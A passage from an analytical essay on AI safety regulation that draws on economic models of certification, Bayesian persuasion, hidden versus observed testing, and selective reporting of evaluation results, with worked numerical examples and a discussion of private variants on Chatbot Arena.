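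DeMarzo and colleagues find that, in their own model, the best minimum pass mark is halfway between the estimate for certified assets and the estimate for uncertified ones. Sellers choose exactly that mark once a regulator makes it the minimum. With estimates of 0.25 and 0.75, it would be 0.5, the same mark that the rule above produces. A regulator that can set standards therefore has little need of a fee. The positive-fee result matters most for a regulator that must accept certificates whatever their standard.

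### When the auditor sets the price

So far the fee has been fixed. Whitmeyer and Zhang leave open how a profit-seeking auditor would choose it, but their example gives an answer for an auditor that has no costs and controls only the price. Its revenue is the fee, γ, times the share of systems that pass. At κ = 0.2, revenue peaks at a fee of 0.225, and the regulator's error is then 0.022. An honest monopolist maximizing its revenue would thus set a fee close to the one the regulator prefers.

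An auditor that also designs the test or the grades can do much more damage. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier whose clients already know their own quality. He found that, in a class of settings, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the value.

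In the extreme case, the certifier passes everyone who pays. Suppose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the regulator rates uncertified systems at 0. If every developer is certified, the regulator rates each system at the average, 0.5. Every developer, including the one with the most dangerous system, will therefore pay a fee just under 0.5 to avoid a rating of 0, and the regulator learns nothing. As with certified ignorance, everyone holds a certificate because going without one is worse.

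Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. In the later *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality. Having a certifier improves both information and quality, though quality remains below the level that full information would produce. Whitmeyer and Zhang's model has no such effect on quality, because the developer can measure its system's safety but not improve it.

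### Why a certifier may prefer a noisy test

Lizzeri's certifier depends on clients knowing their own quality and on buyers seeing who took the test. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, note that it would earn nothing from clients who initially didn't know their quality, since they could openly decline the test. They study such clients when buyers can't see who took the test, which is closer to Whitmeyer and Zhang's setting. In their model, however, the certifier designs the test and can charge separately for running it and for certifying the score. The certifier maximizes the revenue it is guaranteed in every equilibrium.

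In their example, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applied to AI, a system is either unsafe or safe, and the score is the chance that it is safe. Testing is free, and the certifier charges only for certificates. With a perfectly accurate test, the certifier can charge just under 0.5 without risking an equilibrium in which nobody buys a certificate. At a higher price, that equilibrium exists because an uncertified system is valued at 0.5, and even a perfect score would raise its value by less than the fee. Half of all systems are safe, so the certifier earns about 0.25 per system on average.

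The certifier can earn more by blurring the test. Suppose a ninth of unsafe systems and a third of safe ones receive a score of 0.75. Developers with that score also buy certificates, so the certifier sells more at the same price. It cannot make this middle group much larger, because that would create an equilibrium in which developers with the middle score stay silent. Its best test avoids this by spreading the blurred scores continuously from 0.5 to 1, with higher scores more common.

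| Test | Share of systems certified | Certifier's revenue | Regulator's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three scores | 56% | 0.28 | 0.042 |
| Most profitable | 63% | 0.32 | 0.092 |

The errors are calculated from the paper's score distributions. Without a test, the error is 0.25. Under the most profitable test, about one in five certified systems is unsafe. The scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of safety, but the test discards information that the certifier could have supplied for free.

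Haghpanah and colleagues prove that the certifier's best plan always includes a certificate fee but not always a testing fee. If the certifier could charge only for testing, it would choose the fully accurate test. In the example, a ban on certificate fees would reduce the certifier's revenue by about a fifth and eliminate the regulator's error.

This appears to contradict Whitmeyer and Zhang, who find that a fee on certificates makes the regulator better informed. The difference lies in who designs the test. A developer that designs its own test needs a reason to run one, and a fee provides that reason if the developer can avoid paying by staying silent. An auditor that designs the test wants to sell as many certificates as possible, and a fee per certificate rewards it for certifying doubtful systems. A regulator would therefore want to know who built the cyber range before deciding whether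 certificates should cost money.

### Selling the evidence in pieces

The certifier's preference for noise depends on selling a single score. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) lets the certifier divide its evidence into several reports that the client can buy and show separately. In the paper's example, a plot of land is stable enough to build on with probability 3/4, and is unstable only if it has sinkholes and the soil is also too loose. Selling a single accurate report on stability guarantees the engineer 3/16, while selling two accurate reports, one on sinkholes and one on the soil, guarantees almost 1/4.

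The certifier earns more by selling the reports separately because the owner is tempted to buy both. If buyers expect the owner to buy only the sinkhole report, they will pay 1/2 when they see no report. The owner can secretly buy the soil report too, and show it if it is good and the sinkhole report is bad. This gains the owner 1/8 on average, so at any price below 1/8 the owner buys both. As the number of reports grows, the certifier's best tests reveal the asset's value completely.

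The result depends on whether the buyers need both conditions to hold or only one. If they want to put up a taller building, which needs firm soil and no sinkholes, the engineer earns nothing extra by selling the two reports separately. Both cases arise in AI safety. A system may be acceptable if it either lacks a dangerous ability or has safeguards that hold, as with the first plot. It may also have to be safe with respect to both cyberattacks and biology, as with the taller building.

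How the certifier packages its evidence can reverse the result. In *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026), Kremer, Lichtig and Schreiber found that when the certifier bears a cost for providing information and sells a menu of single-score tests, the most profitable tests reveal nothing. Theory therefore gives no general answer to how much a profit-seeking certifier reveals, even when every certificate is honest.

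### A regulator that writes the standard

A regulator may be able to write the standard while a private auditor still sets the fee. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) analyzes this arrangement for a seller who can keep the good if the price is too low, and for whom the good's value depends on its quality. Without regulation, the certifier chooses a precise test and sets the fee so that only some sellers buy it. Sellers with bad results then pass as untested, as in Dye's model.

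The regulator can get more information to the market by making the test less precise. If certification costs less than the expected gains from trade, the best standard lumps together all results below a cut-off and reports the rest exactly. This makes the worst possible result less damaging, so the certifier earns the most by selling to everyone. Buyers then know that every seller has a result and would assume that a withheld one is bad, so sellers disclose their results.

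Asseyer and Weksler point to two markets that fit this pattern. Credit agencies rate bonds on a scale of about twenty grades, and only around half of American municipal bonds carry a rating. The Energy Star label has at most three grades and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. These markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The coarse standard works by attracting sellers who would otherwise not seek certification, and that reason for it would disappear if the law required them to certify. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) describes the contrast in American appliance labels. The voluntary Energy Star label confirms only that a product meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use.

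## Regulators that can refuse or withdraw a model

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's analysis, the developer benefits from every rise in the regulator's estimate. But many regulators can only license an AI model or refuse it, and once it is on the market, leave it there or withdraw it. If such a regulator requires an estimate of 0.7, a developer gains nothing by moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 and a great deal by moving it from 0.69 to 0.7. The value of observing the tests then depends on whether the developer minds selling an unsafe model and whether it knows the regulator's threshold.

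### A licence with a known bar

Suppose that an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator's estimate is now the chance that the model is safe, so it starts at 0.5. The regulator's safety standard is 0.7, so it licenses any model that it believes has at least a 70% chance of being safe. The developer wants the licence whether or not the model is safe. Testing and certification are free, and the regulator sees which test the developer runs.

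With a perfectly accurate test, the developer would get a licence half the time. It does better with a lenient test that passes every safe model and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Five models in seven then pass, and the regulator licenses them all because 70% of them are safe. Every model that fails is unsafe.

Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out the general method in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that belief reaches at least 50%. Under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge makes no mistake, because half of those convicted are guilty, which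 meets the 50% threshold.

The same reasoning determines the developer's test. The test never fails a safe model, because that would lose the developer a licence. A pass raises the estimate exactly to the bar, because if it went any higher, the developer could let more unsafe models pass and still get the licence. The chance of a pass is therefore the starting estimate divided by the bar, here 0.5/0.7.

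So the developer tests openly, as in Escudé's example, because the regulator would refuse an untested model anyway. But the regulator gains nothing from the test. Suppose it gets a payoff of 1 for licensing a safe model and 7/3 for refusing an unsafe one, which makes it indifferent between licensing and refusing when the probability that a model is safe is 0.7. Refusing every model without testing would give it an expected payoff of half of 7/3, or 1.167. With the test, it gets 0.5 from the safe models it licenses and 0.667 from the unsafe ones it refuses, which also adds up to 1.167. The benefit of licensing safe models is cancelled by the harm from the unsafe ones that are also licensed. A perfect test would have given the regulator 1.667.

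Again as in Escudé's example, hiding the testing changes nothing if an auditor can certify the developer's estimate exactly. The regulator cannot grant a licence without a certificate, because the developer would then skip the test and the regulator would be licensing models with only a 0.5 probability of being safe. The developer therefore needs a certificate for at least 0.7, and no honest test can produce one more than five times in seven. It also has no reason to keep testing in secret, because after a pass it has the licence and after a fail it knows that the model is unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a related result that holds for any preferences. Letting the sender withhold verifiable results does not change the outcome, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran.

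The regulator would do better if it stuck to a standard higher than its true one. The table shows what happens when a regulator whose true standard is 0.7 does this.

| Bar for a licence | Models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71% | 43% | 1.167 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% | 1.375 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 11% | 1.537 |

As with minimum standards for certificates, the regulator would be tempted to relax the higher bar unless a law fixed it. Legislators would need to know something about what tests can show, since a bar of 0.9 blocks every model if the best available test can only reach 0.85.

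If developers already know how good their models are, a regulator can instead make a licence unattractive to those who don't comply. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that charges a fee to enter the market and makes the value of the licence depend on test evidence. Suppose the regulator wants only models that handle at least 90% of test prompts safely. It could charge $9 million for a licence that is worth $10 million if the model handles one randomly drawn prompt safely, and nothing if it doesn't. Only developers whose models handle more than 90% of prompts safely would expect to make money.

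Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can separate the two groups perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Checklists tend to violate that condition. Suppose that a model needs a score of at least 0.6 on both a cyber test and a biology test. One model scores 0.4 and 1, another scores 1 and 0.4, and both fail. A developer that sends half of its requests to each model scores 0.7 on both tests and passes, without making either model safer. The fee in Singh and colleagues' scheme serves a different purpose from Whitmeyer and Zhang's certification fee. It keeps out developers who know that their models fall short, but it gives developers no reason to find out whether their models do.

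### A developer with its own safety standard

A developer that cares only about the licence is an extreme case, since lawsuits and damage to its reputation give a real developer some reason to keep an unsafe model off the market. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studies a developer and a regulator who agree on what to do with models they know are safe or unsafe but disagree when they are unsure, because the developer has the lower safety standard. She mainly applies her analysis to medicines already on sale, which companies continue to study and the regulator can withdraw.

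The developer can test without cost until a deadline and can stop at any moment. While it tests, a conclusive result may arrive that reveals whether the model is safe. Such results arrive at rate λ₁ if the model is safe and at a lower rate λ₀ if it is unsafe. A long wait without a result is therefore a mildly bad sign, and the odds that the model is safe fall according to

odds at time t = starting odds × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t).

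At the deadline, the regulator keeps the model on the market or withdraws it. Each side gets a payoff of 1 if a safe model stays and s/(1 − s) if an unsafe one is withdrawn, where s is that side's own safety standard. As before, a standard of 0.7 gives 7/3.

In Herresthal's model, the regulator sees both the tests and their results when testing is observed. When testing is unobserved, the regulator doesn't know how long the developer tested or what it found unless the developer submits its record. The developer must submit the whole record or none of it.

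Suppose, for illustration, that the starting estimate is 0.8, the regulator's standard is 0.7, results arrive at a rate of 2 for a safe model and 1 for an unsafe one, and the deadline is 1. If no result arrives, the estimate falls to 0.7 at time 0.54 and to 0.595 at the deadline.

### Why an observed developer stops early

Suppose first that the developer's standard is 0.3, so that it values the removal of an unsafe model at 0.43. Under observed testing, the developer has no reason to stop testing before time 0.54, because a conclusive result would lead to a decision both sides want, and without one the regulator would still keep the model.

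If the developer continues testing past time 0.54 without a result, the estimated chance that the model is safe will fall below 0.7, and the regulator will withdraw a model that the developer still wants to sell. If the developer stops at 0.54, the model stays on the market and has a 70% chance of being safe, so the developer's expected payoff is 0.7. If it tests until the deadline, the regulator will withdraw every unsafe model, which contributes 0.3 × 0.43, or 0.13, to the expected payoff. But a safe model will stay on the market only if a conclusive result arrives in the remaining time. This has a 60% chance of happening and adds 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42. Continuing therefore has an expected payoff of 0.55, so the developer stops. By then its tests have exposed 42% of unsafe models, and the regulator leaves the rest on the market.

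When the regulator can't observe testing, the same developer tests until the deadline. It reports its record if it has found the model unsafe and otherwise says nothing. All developers with safe models stay silent, as do 37% of those with unsafe ones, so a silent developer's model has a 92% chance of being safe. The regulator therefore rightly keeps it. The extra testing raises the share of unsafe models withdrawn to 63% without removing any safe ones, and the regulator's payoff rises from 0.994 to 1.095.

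A developer with a standard of 0.55 behaves differently when observed. It values the removal of an unsafe model at 1.22, so at time 0.54 it expects 0.79 from continuing to test and 0.7 from stopping, and it tests until the deadline. The regulator sees all the testing and withdraws any model not proved safe. If the testing is unobserved, the developer again reports only proof that the model is unsafe. The regulator then unknowingly keeps the 18% of models for which no result arrived, each with a 59.5% chance of being safe. It would have withdrawn all of them if it had seen the records.

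| Developer's standard | Testing | Unsafe models withdrawn | Safe models kept | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Observed | 42% | 100% | 0.994 | 0.836 |
| 0.3 | Unobserved | 63% | 100% | 1.095 | 0.854 |
| 0.55 | Observed | 100% | 86% | 1.158 | 0.936 |
| 0.55 | Unobserved | 63% | 100% | 1.095 | 0.955 |

In this example, both sides gain from unobserved testing when the developer's standard is below about 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.595, the developer gains and the regulator loses. From 0.595 upwards, the developer would also want to withdraw a model for which no result arrived, so observation makes no difference. A regulator therefore has more reason to observe a fairly careful developer than a lax one.

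Herresthal obtains these results for the equilibrium that the developer prefers. In another equilibrium, the regulator withdraws the model whenever the developer reports nothing, so the developer discloses its whole record and the outcome is the same as under observed testing. In both equilibria, not observing the tests never hurts a regulator facing the developer with a standard of 0.3, and never helps one facing the developer with a standard of 0.55.

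### What the gain from not watching depends on

When the regulator doesn't observe the testing, the developer's own standard alone determines the outcome. Herresthal points out that the outcome would be the same if the developer could only make a recommendation without evidence, or if the regulator let the developer decide. The regulator accepts the developer's decisions, even though the developer is less cautious, because they are based on better information.

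If the developer wants to sell the model whether or not it is safe, the two regimes give the same payoffs. With a starting estimate of 0.8, the developer doesn't test in either regime, because the regulator already favours keeping the model. With a starting estimate below 0.7, the regulator won't keep the model if the developer reports nothing, so the developer needs the same evidence in both regimes. Herresthal also cites a contrary result from Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in which the developer wants only approval but can choose how informative each test in a series is. When the tests are hidden, the developer chooses a more informative test, because only a strong result persuades the regulator that the developer would not have kept trying after a failure.

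In Herresthal's setting, a developer with even a slight dislike of unsafe models keeps testing when unobserved, but only because testing is free. In the example, where keeping a safe model on the market has a value of 1, unobserved testing is worth 0.054 to the developer with a standard of 0.3 and about 0.001 to one with a standard of 0.01. A modest compute bill would stop the second developer from testing, and the regulator would then gain nothing by not observing it.

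The result also depends on what a lack of findings means. Herresthal has in mind drug trials that produce weak warning signs, such as patients dropping out. In much AI testing, by contrast, the estimate of a model's safety goes up when experts try for weeks to get dangerous help from it and fail. When a lack of findings is good news, the observed developer never has a reason to stop early, since further testing can only raise the estimate or reveal a danger that both the developer and the regulator would want to act on. Herresthal notes that the regulator then cannot do strictly better by not observing the testing.

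The developer must also be confident that the regulator will accept silence. If it thinks the regulator may be stricter than expected, it will disclose proof of safety whenever it has it, and the regulator will take silence to mean that it has none. The developer then faces the same choice as under observation, although Herresthal finds that the regulator can solve this by announcing that its standard is low enough. Delay can have a similar effect. If both sides lose by waiting for a decision, a developer reports conclusive evidence of safety at once, and the regulator assumes the worst about developers that are still silent later.

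### Licensing before release

In the example, the regulator starts out in favour of keeping the model, which fits a product already on the market. Under a licensing law, the regulator may start out against it. In that case, the regulator gains by observing the tests in Herresthal's version with conclusive results. It would refuse the model without further evidence, so more testing cannot leave the observed developer worse off, and the developer tests until the deadline.

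The answer can change if evidence builds up gradually. In a second version, the estimate moves up and down in small random steps and tends to drift towards the truth. It can now climb to the regulator's standard, and an observed developer with a low enough standard of its own stops testing as soon as the estimate gets there.

Suppose the starting estimate is 0.6, the regulator's standard is 0.7, the developer's standard is 0.15 and the deadline is 1, with the same speed of learning as in Herresthal's paper. These figures come from her formulas.

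| Testing | Safe models licensed | Unsafe models licensed | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 95% | 61% | 0.933 |
| Unobserved | 98% | 53% | 1.029 |

A regulator that refused every model would also get 0.933. The regulator again gains nothing from observing the testing, for the same reason as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis, which is that every licensed model has an estimate of exactly 0.7. This developer cannot design its test, but it achieves much the same result by choosing when to stop testing.

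Without observation, the developer has no reason to stop at 0.7. It learns all it can and drops the model only if the estimate ends below 0.15. That standard is very low, but nearly half of the unsafe models fail it. The regulator licenses the models the developer keeps, based on the developer's silence, and on average they have a 74% chance of being safe.

Unobserved testing before release helps only in a fairly narrow range, where the developer is lax enough to stop early when watched but careful enough for the regulator to trust its silence. At a developer's standard of 0.1, the regulator's payoff without observation falls to 0.950, because the developer drops fewer unsafe models. If the payoff falls much further, the regulator no longer grants a licence when the developer stays silent.

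### Opening the record at random

Herresthal considers a rule between the regulator seeing every record and seeing none. At the deadline, the regulator sees the developer's full record with a fixed probability, whatever the developer found. Otherwise, the developer decides whether to submit it. The developer knows the probability while testing. The regulator is inspecting tests that the developer ran itself, so this is not a covert audit.

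In the first example, with the starting estimate of 0.8, a chance of inspection helps the regulator because the regulator can then withdraw models for which no result arrived. But it also restores part of the developer's reason to stop early. The best inspection probability for the regulator is the highest one at which the developer is still willing to test until the deadline, which is about 24% for the developer with a standard of 0.3. The regulator's payoff is then 1.110, compared with 1.095 if it never sees the record and 0.994 if it always does. The developer's payoff drops back to 0.836, the same as under observed testing, so the regulator receives the whole gain over observed testing.

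The best probability varies a good deal with the developer's standard.

| Developer's standard | Best chance of seeing the record | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.103 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 1.110 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 1.126 |
| 0.48 or above | 100% | 1.158 |

A regulator that doesn't know the standard should inspect too rarely rather than too often. If it inspects 12% of the time when 24% would be best, its payoff falls by less than 0.01. If it inspects slightly more than 24% of the time, the developer stops at time 0.54 and the regulator's payoff falls to 0.994, the same as if it had watched throughout. Herresthal compares her result with work by Dahm and colleagues (2018), who found that imperfect enforcement of disclosure rules can be best because strict monitoring makes some firms give up their trials. Their argument relies on differences between firms, whereas hers applies to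 a single developer.

In this example, moving from full observation to none adds 0.101 to the regulator's payoff, and choosing the best probability of inspection adds only another 0.015. For the developer with a standard of 0.55, however, any reduction in inspection is a loss. A regulator would therefore need a fairly good idea of a developer's attitude to safety before using this rule, and developers would have an obvious reason to misrepresent that attitude.

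### When the developer does not know the bar

In both analyses so far, the developer knows exactly which estimate the regulator requires. In Shishkin's analysis, the regulator licenses a model if its estimate of the model's safety exceeds a certain bar, and the developer knows only how likely each possible bar is. Safety is again measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer wants the licence however safe the model is, and it can design any test at no cost.

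The developer obtains hard evidence of the test result with a fixed probability, which Shishkin calls reliability. Otherwise it has nothing to show and cannot prove that it has nothing, as in Dye's analysis. The test may have been inconclusive, or it may not have finished before the regulator had to decide. When the developer discloses a result, the certificate also describes the test, so the regulator fails to see the test only when the developer discloses nothing.

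Shishkin assumes that the bar is most likely to fall within one range above the starting estimate. The chance of a licence then rises slowly when the estimate is low, fastest around the most likely bar, and slowly again above it. Before testing, the developer wants the regulator to receive detailed evidence about weaker models. In Shishkin's example of an entrepreneur seeking investment, a moderately poor result still gives some chance of funding, while a very poor one gives none. But an entrepreneur who already has a poor result does better still by claiming to have none. A developer designing a test therefore has to allow for the results it will later want to hide.

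When reliability is low, the developer chooses a pass/fail test in both regimes, but the pass mark is always higher if the testing is unobserved. When reliability is high, the developer chooses the same test in both regimes, which hides the worst results, certifies a middle range exactly and gives all the best models the same pass.

This happens because the pass mark affects how the regulator interprets silence. When the regulator observes the testing, a developer that raises its pass mark makes silence look worse, because more of the silent developers have failed. The developer therefore keeps the mark low to protect itself in case it has no pass to report. When the regulator cannot see the test, secretly raising the pass mark makes a pass worth more without changing how the regulator interprets silence. The developer raises it but, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's analysis, gains nothing because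 the regulator expects the increase.

As tests become more reliable, the observed developer raises its pass mark because it is less likely to be left without evidence. But the unobserved developer lowers its mark so that it can certify more often, because its silence becomes more suspicious.

Shishkin's theorems compare the pass marks in the two regimes. They do not rank the regimes for the regulator, but a ranking follows from his formulas. Within the range that the developer would choose, a higher pass mark gives the regulator more informative evidence, which Shishkin proves makes the regulator better off on average, however the bars are distributed. The regulator therefore does better with unobserved testing when reliability is low, and equally well in both regimes when it is high.

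The table applies his conditions to his illustration, in which safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The most likely bar is 0.6, and bars further from it are steadily less likely. As in earlier sections, the table uses the squared error of the regulator's estimate, which is 0.0833 without any evidence.

| Reliability | Pass mark, observed | Pass mark, unobserved | Squared error, observed | Squared error, unobserved |
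|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.0793 | 0.0775 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.0691 | 0.0670 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 |

At 20% reliability, the evidence reduces the regulator's error by 46% more when the regulator doesn't observe the testing. The advantage is 15% at 50% reliability, and it disappears at about 72% and above. Making the tests more reliable helps the regulator much more than leaving them unobserved. Raising reliability from 20% to 50% cuts the error by about 0.010 whether or not the regulator observes the testing, while leaving the testing unobserved cuts it by about 0.002.

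The developer would rather be observed. It could still choose the test it would have run unobserved and get the same payoff, so having other tests to choose from can only help it. Both sides have the same preferences about observation as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's analysis, although in Shishkin's the regulator makes a yes-or-no decision and neither the test nor the certificate costs anything.

Uncertainty about the bar also makes observed tests useful to the regulator, which they are not when the developer knows the bar. A developer that knows the bar is 0.7 produces passes that support an estimate of exactly 0.7. One that has to guess aims for an estimate that would satisfy many possible regulators, so those with lower bars get better evidence than they needed. Herresthal's regulator, by contrast, gains from unobserved testing only if the developer is sure that silence will be enough. Whether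 a regulator should publish its safety standard therefore depends on whether the developer would hold back an unsafe model of its own accord.

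## Developers that run many tests and report the best

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a certificate covers everything the developer has learnt, but in practice AI auditors usually confirm a single result. A developer can therefore run several tests and show only the favourable results, without anyone falsifying anything. This is known as selective reporting.

Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain kind of test by luck 10% of the time. If the developer runs n independent tests of that kind, the chance of at least one pass is

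1 − 0.9ⁿ.

For ten tests, that is 65%. An honest auditor who checks the records of the successful run can truthfully certify it.

The harm depends on whether the regulator accounts for the developer's selection of which results to show. In the table below, half of all models are safe, a safe model passes each test 90% of the time, and the developer shows one pass if it has any. A regulator that ignores this selection estimates a 90% chance that the model is safe if the developer shows a pass, and a 10% chance if it shows none. A regulator that knows how many tests the developer ran can correct these estimates.

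| Tests run | Unsafe models with a pass to show | True chance of safety after a pass | Squared error, regulator corrects | Squared error, face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 0.197 | 0.271 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 0.234 | 0.361 |

With no evidence, the error would be 0.25. When the developer runs ten tests and reports the best, a regulator that doesn't correct for selection does worse than one that ignores the testing. A regulator that does correct for it still learns something, mainly because a model with no pass in ten tries is almost certainly unsafe. If the developer had shown all ten results, the error would have been about 0.0005.

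The chance of a lucky result grows this quickly only if the tests are independent. If the developer repeats the same prompts and the model gives the same answers each time, ten runs are no more likely to produce a lucky result than one.

A regulator that sees a developer run ten tests, but not the results, can infer most of what the developer leaves out. It can treat every unreported result as a failure, as in the unravelling argument, so the developer has reason to show every pass if certificates are free. Observed testing may then be better, as Whitmeyer and Zhang concede, provided the developer would still run the tests while being watched.

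### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented example in AI concerns a ranking of general ability, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, members of the public enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested several versions of a model there and published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

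The leaderboard did not publish these private tests. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,900 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They acknowledge that models can answer wrongly, and that the period happened to coincide with Meta's launch. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely they appeared.

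How much a developer gains from this is disputed. One part of the researchers' paper gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while another gives about 100 points from testing ten. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

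In a small experiment on the live site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped. The margins of identical models should overlap, but a developer that publishes the higher score still benefits from luck. If the reported margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, luck would add an average of about 6 points to the better of two identical copies and about 21 points to the best of 27.

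Arena's stronger argument is that a released model keeps collecting votes that played no part in its selection. If it receives as many new votes as it had at the start, the effect of the early luck roughly halves. A certificate for a cyber-range exercise gets no such correction unless someone repeats the exercise.

New votes do not help when the chosen version is better suited to the test itself. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be real, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a version can also win votes without being the one that customers will use. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The equivalent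 in safety testing would be to certify a heavily guarded version of a model and release a different one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the problem of hidden scores. The rules have since become clearer, but the problem remains. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, lets any developer test several unreleased variants, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately. If the developer releases one, its score is preliminary until it has received enough new votes.

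### How large a lead has to be

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without undermining its published lead. The answer depends on how alike the variants are, because similar models tend to get lucky on the same questions. Under their assumptions, 27 related variants give a developer as many chances at a lucky high score as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

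They applied the method to 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 cases the gap was too small to show that one model was better than the other, even if each developer had tested only one model. One of the other three gaps lost its statistical support if the developer had tried as few as three variants. Ordinary noise was therefore a much more common problem than hidden selection. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead survived every correction they applied.

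The required lead over the pass mark grows slowly with the number of attempts. Keeping the chance of a lucky pass at 5% requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors for a developer that tries once, where a standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score. The required lead rises to 2.57 standard errors for the best of ten independent attempts and 2.89 for the best of 27. A regulator could therefore guard fairly well against lucky passes by requiring a comfortable margin, but this would not protect it against a developer that had chosen an easy test.

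It is hard to judge how similar the variants are, even with full data. In one family of five related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. About nine-tenths of the noise in that average came from a small mathematics test, on which the models' results were much less similar.

### What is known about safety tests

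Neither study measures how often developers withhold unfavourable safety results. Developers have a similar incentive, but in a test for dangerous abilities they usually want the model to fail. A developer can run the test with several sets of tools and prompts and report the set with which the model did worst. It can also stop looking for tools and prompts that would help the model do better.

Outsiders have few independent results to check developers' reports against. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from AI evaluations of all kinds, covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Differences in test settings could explain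 many of these gaps, so the gaps do not prove selective reporting, but they do suggest that developers have many defensible settings to choose from.

### What a regulator can infer from selected evidence

Selecting which results to report does not necessarily make the evidence less useful if the regulator knows exactly how they were selected. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection the evaluator expects can make evidence either more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed. Accuracy improves when the noise is normally distributed.

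Suppose a model's test scores vary around its true level with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten scores is on average 15 points too high, but it varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 6. A regulator that knows the developer ran ten tests can subtract 15 and get a better estimate than one ordinary score would give. The average of all ten scores would be better still, with a standard deviation of about 3. But if the regulator can't tell whether the developer ran one test or twenty, the right correction could be anything from 0 to 19 points, and the highest score is no longer a better guide than one ordinary score.

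A regulator that doesn't know the number of tests can still draw conclusions from what they cost. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies a sender who gathers imperfect signals one at a time, in private, and can hide the bad ones. They find that the sender can persuade the receiver by showing enough good signals, as long as the signals are accurate enough.

A simpler case than theirs shows why. Suppose a licence is worth 100 times the cost of a test and the developer already knows whether its model is safe. With the pass rates used above, a developer with an unsafe model needs ten tests, on average, for each pass. If the regulator asks for one pass, the developer will pay for those ten tests. If the regulator asks for eleven, the developer would need about 110 tests, which would cost more than the licence is worth, so it doesn't try. A developer with a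 safe model needs only about 12 tests to get eleven passes. The regulator can therefore take eleven passes as a sign of safety without knowing how many failures the developer has hidden.

The number of passes the regulator requires has to rise with the value of the licence. If the licence were worth the cost of 100,000 tests, the regulator would have to require more than 10,000 passes, all from independent tests. An automated test can cost very little compared with the value of a major release, so this approach suits expensive tests better, such as long exercises with human experts.

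### Do people allow for selection?

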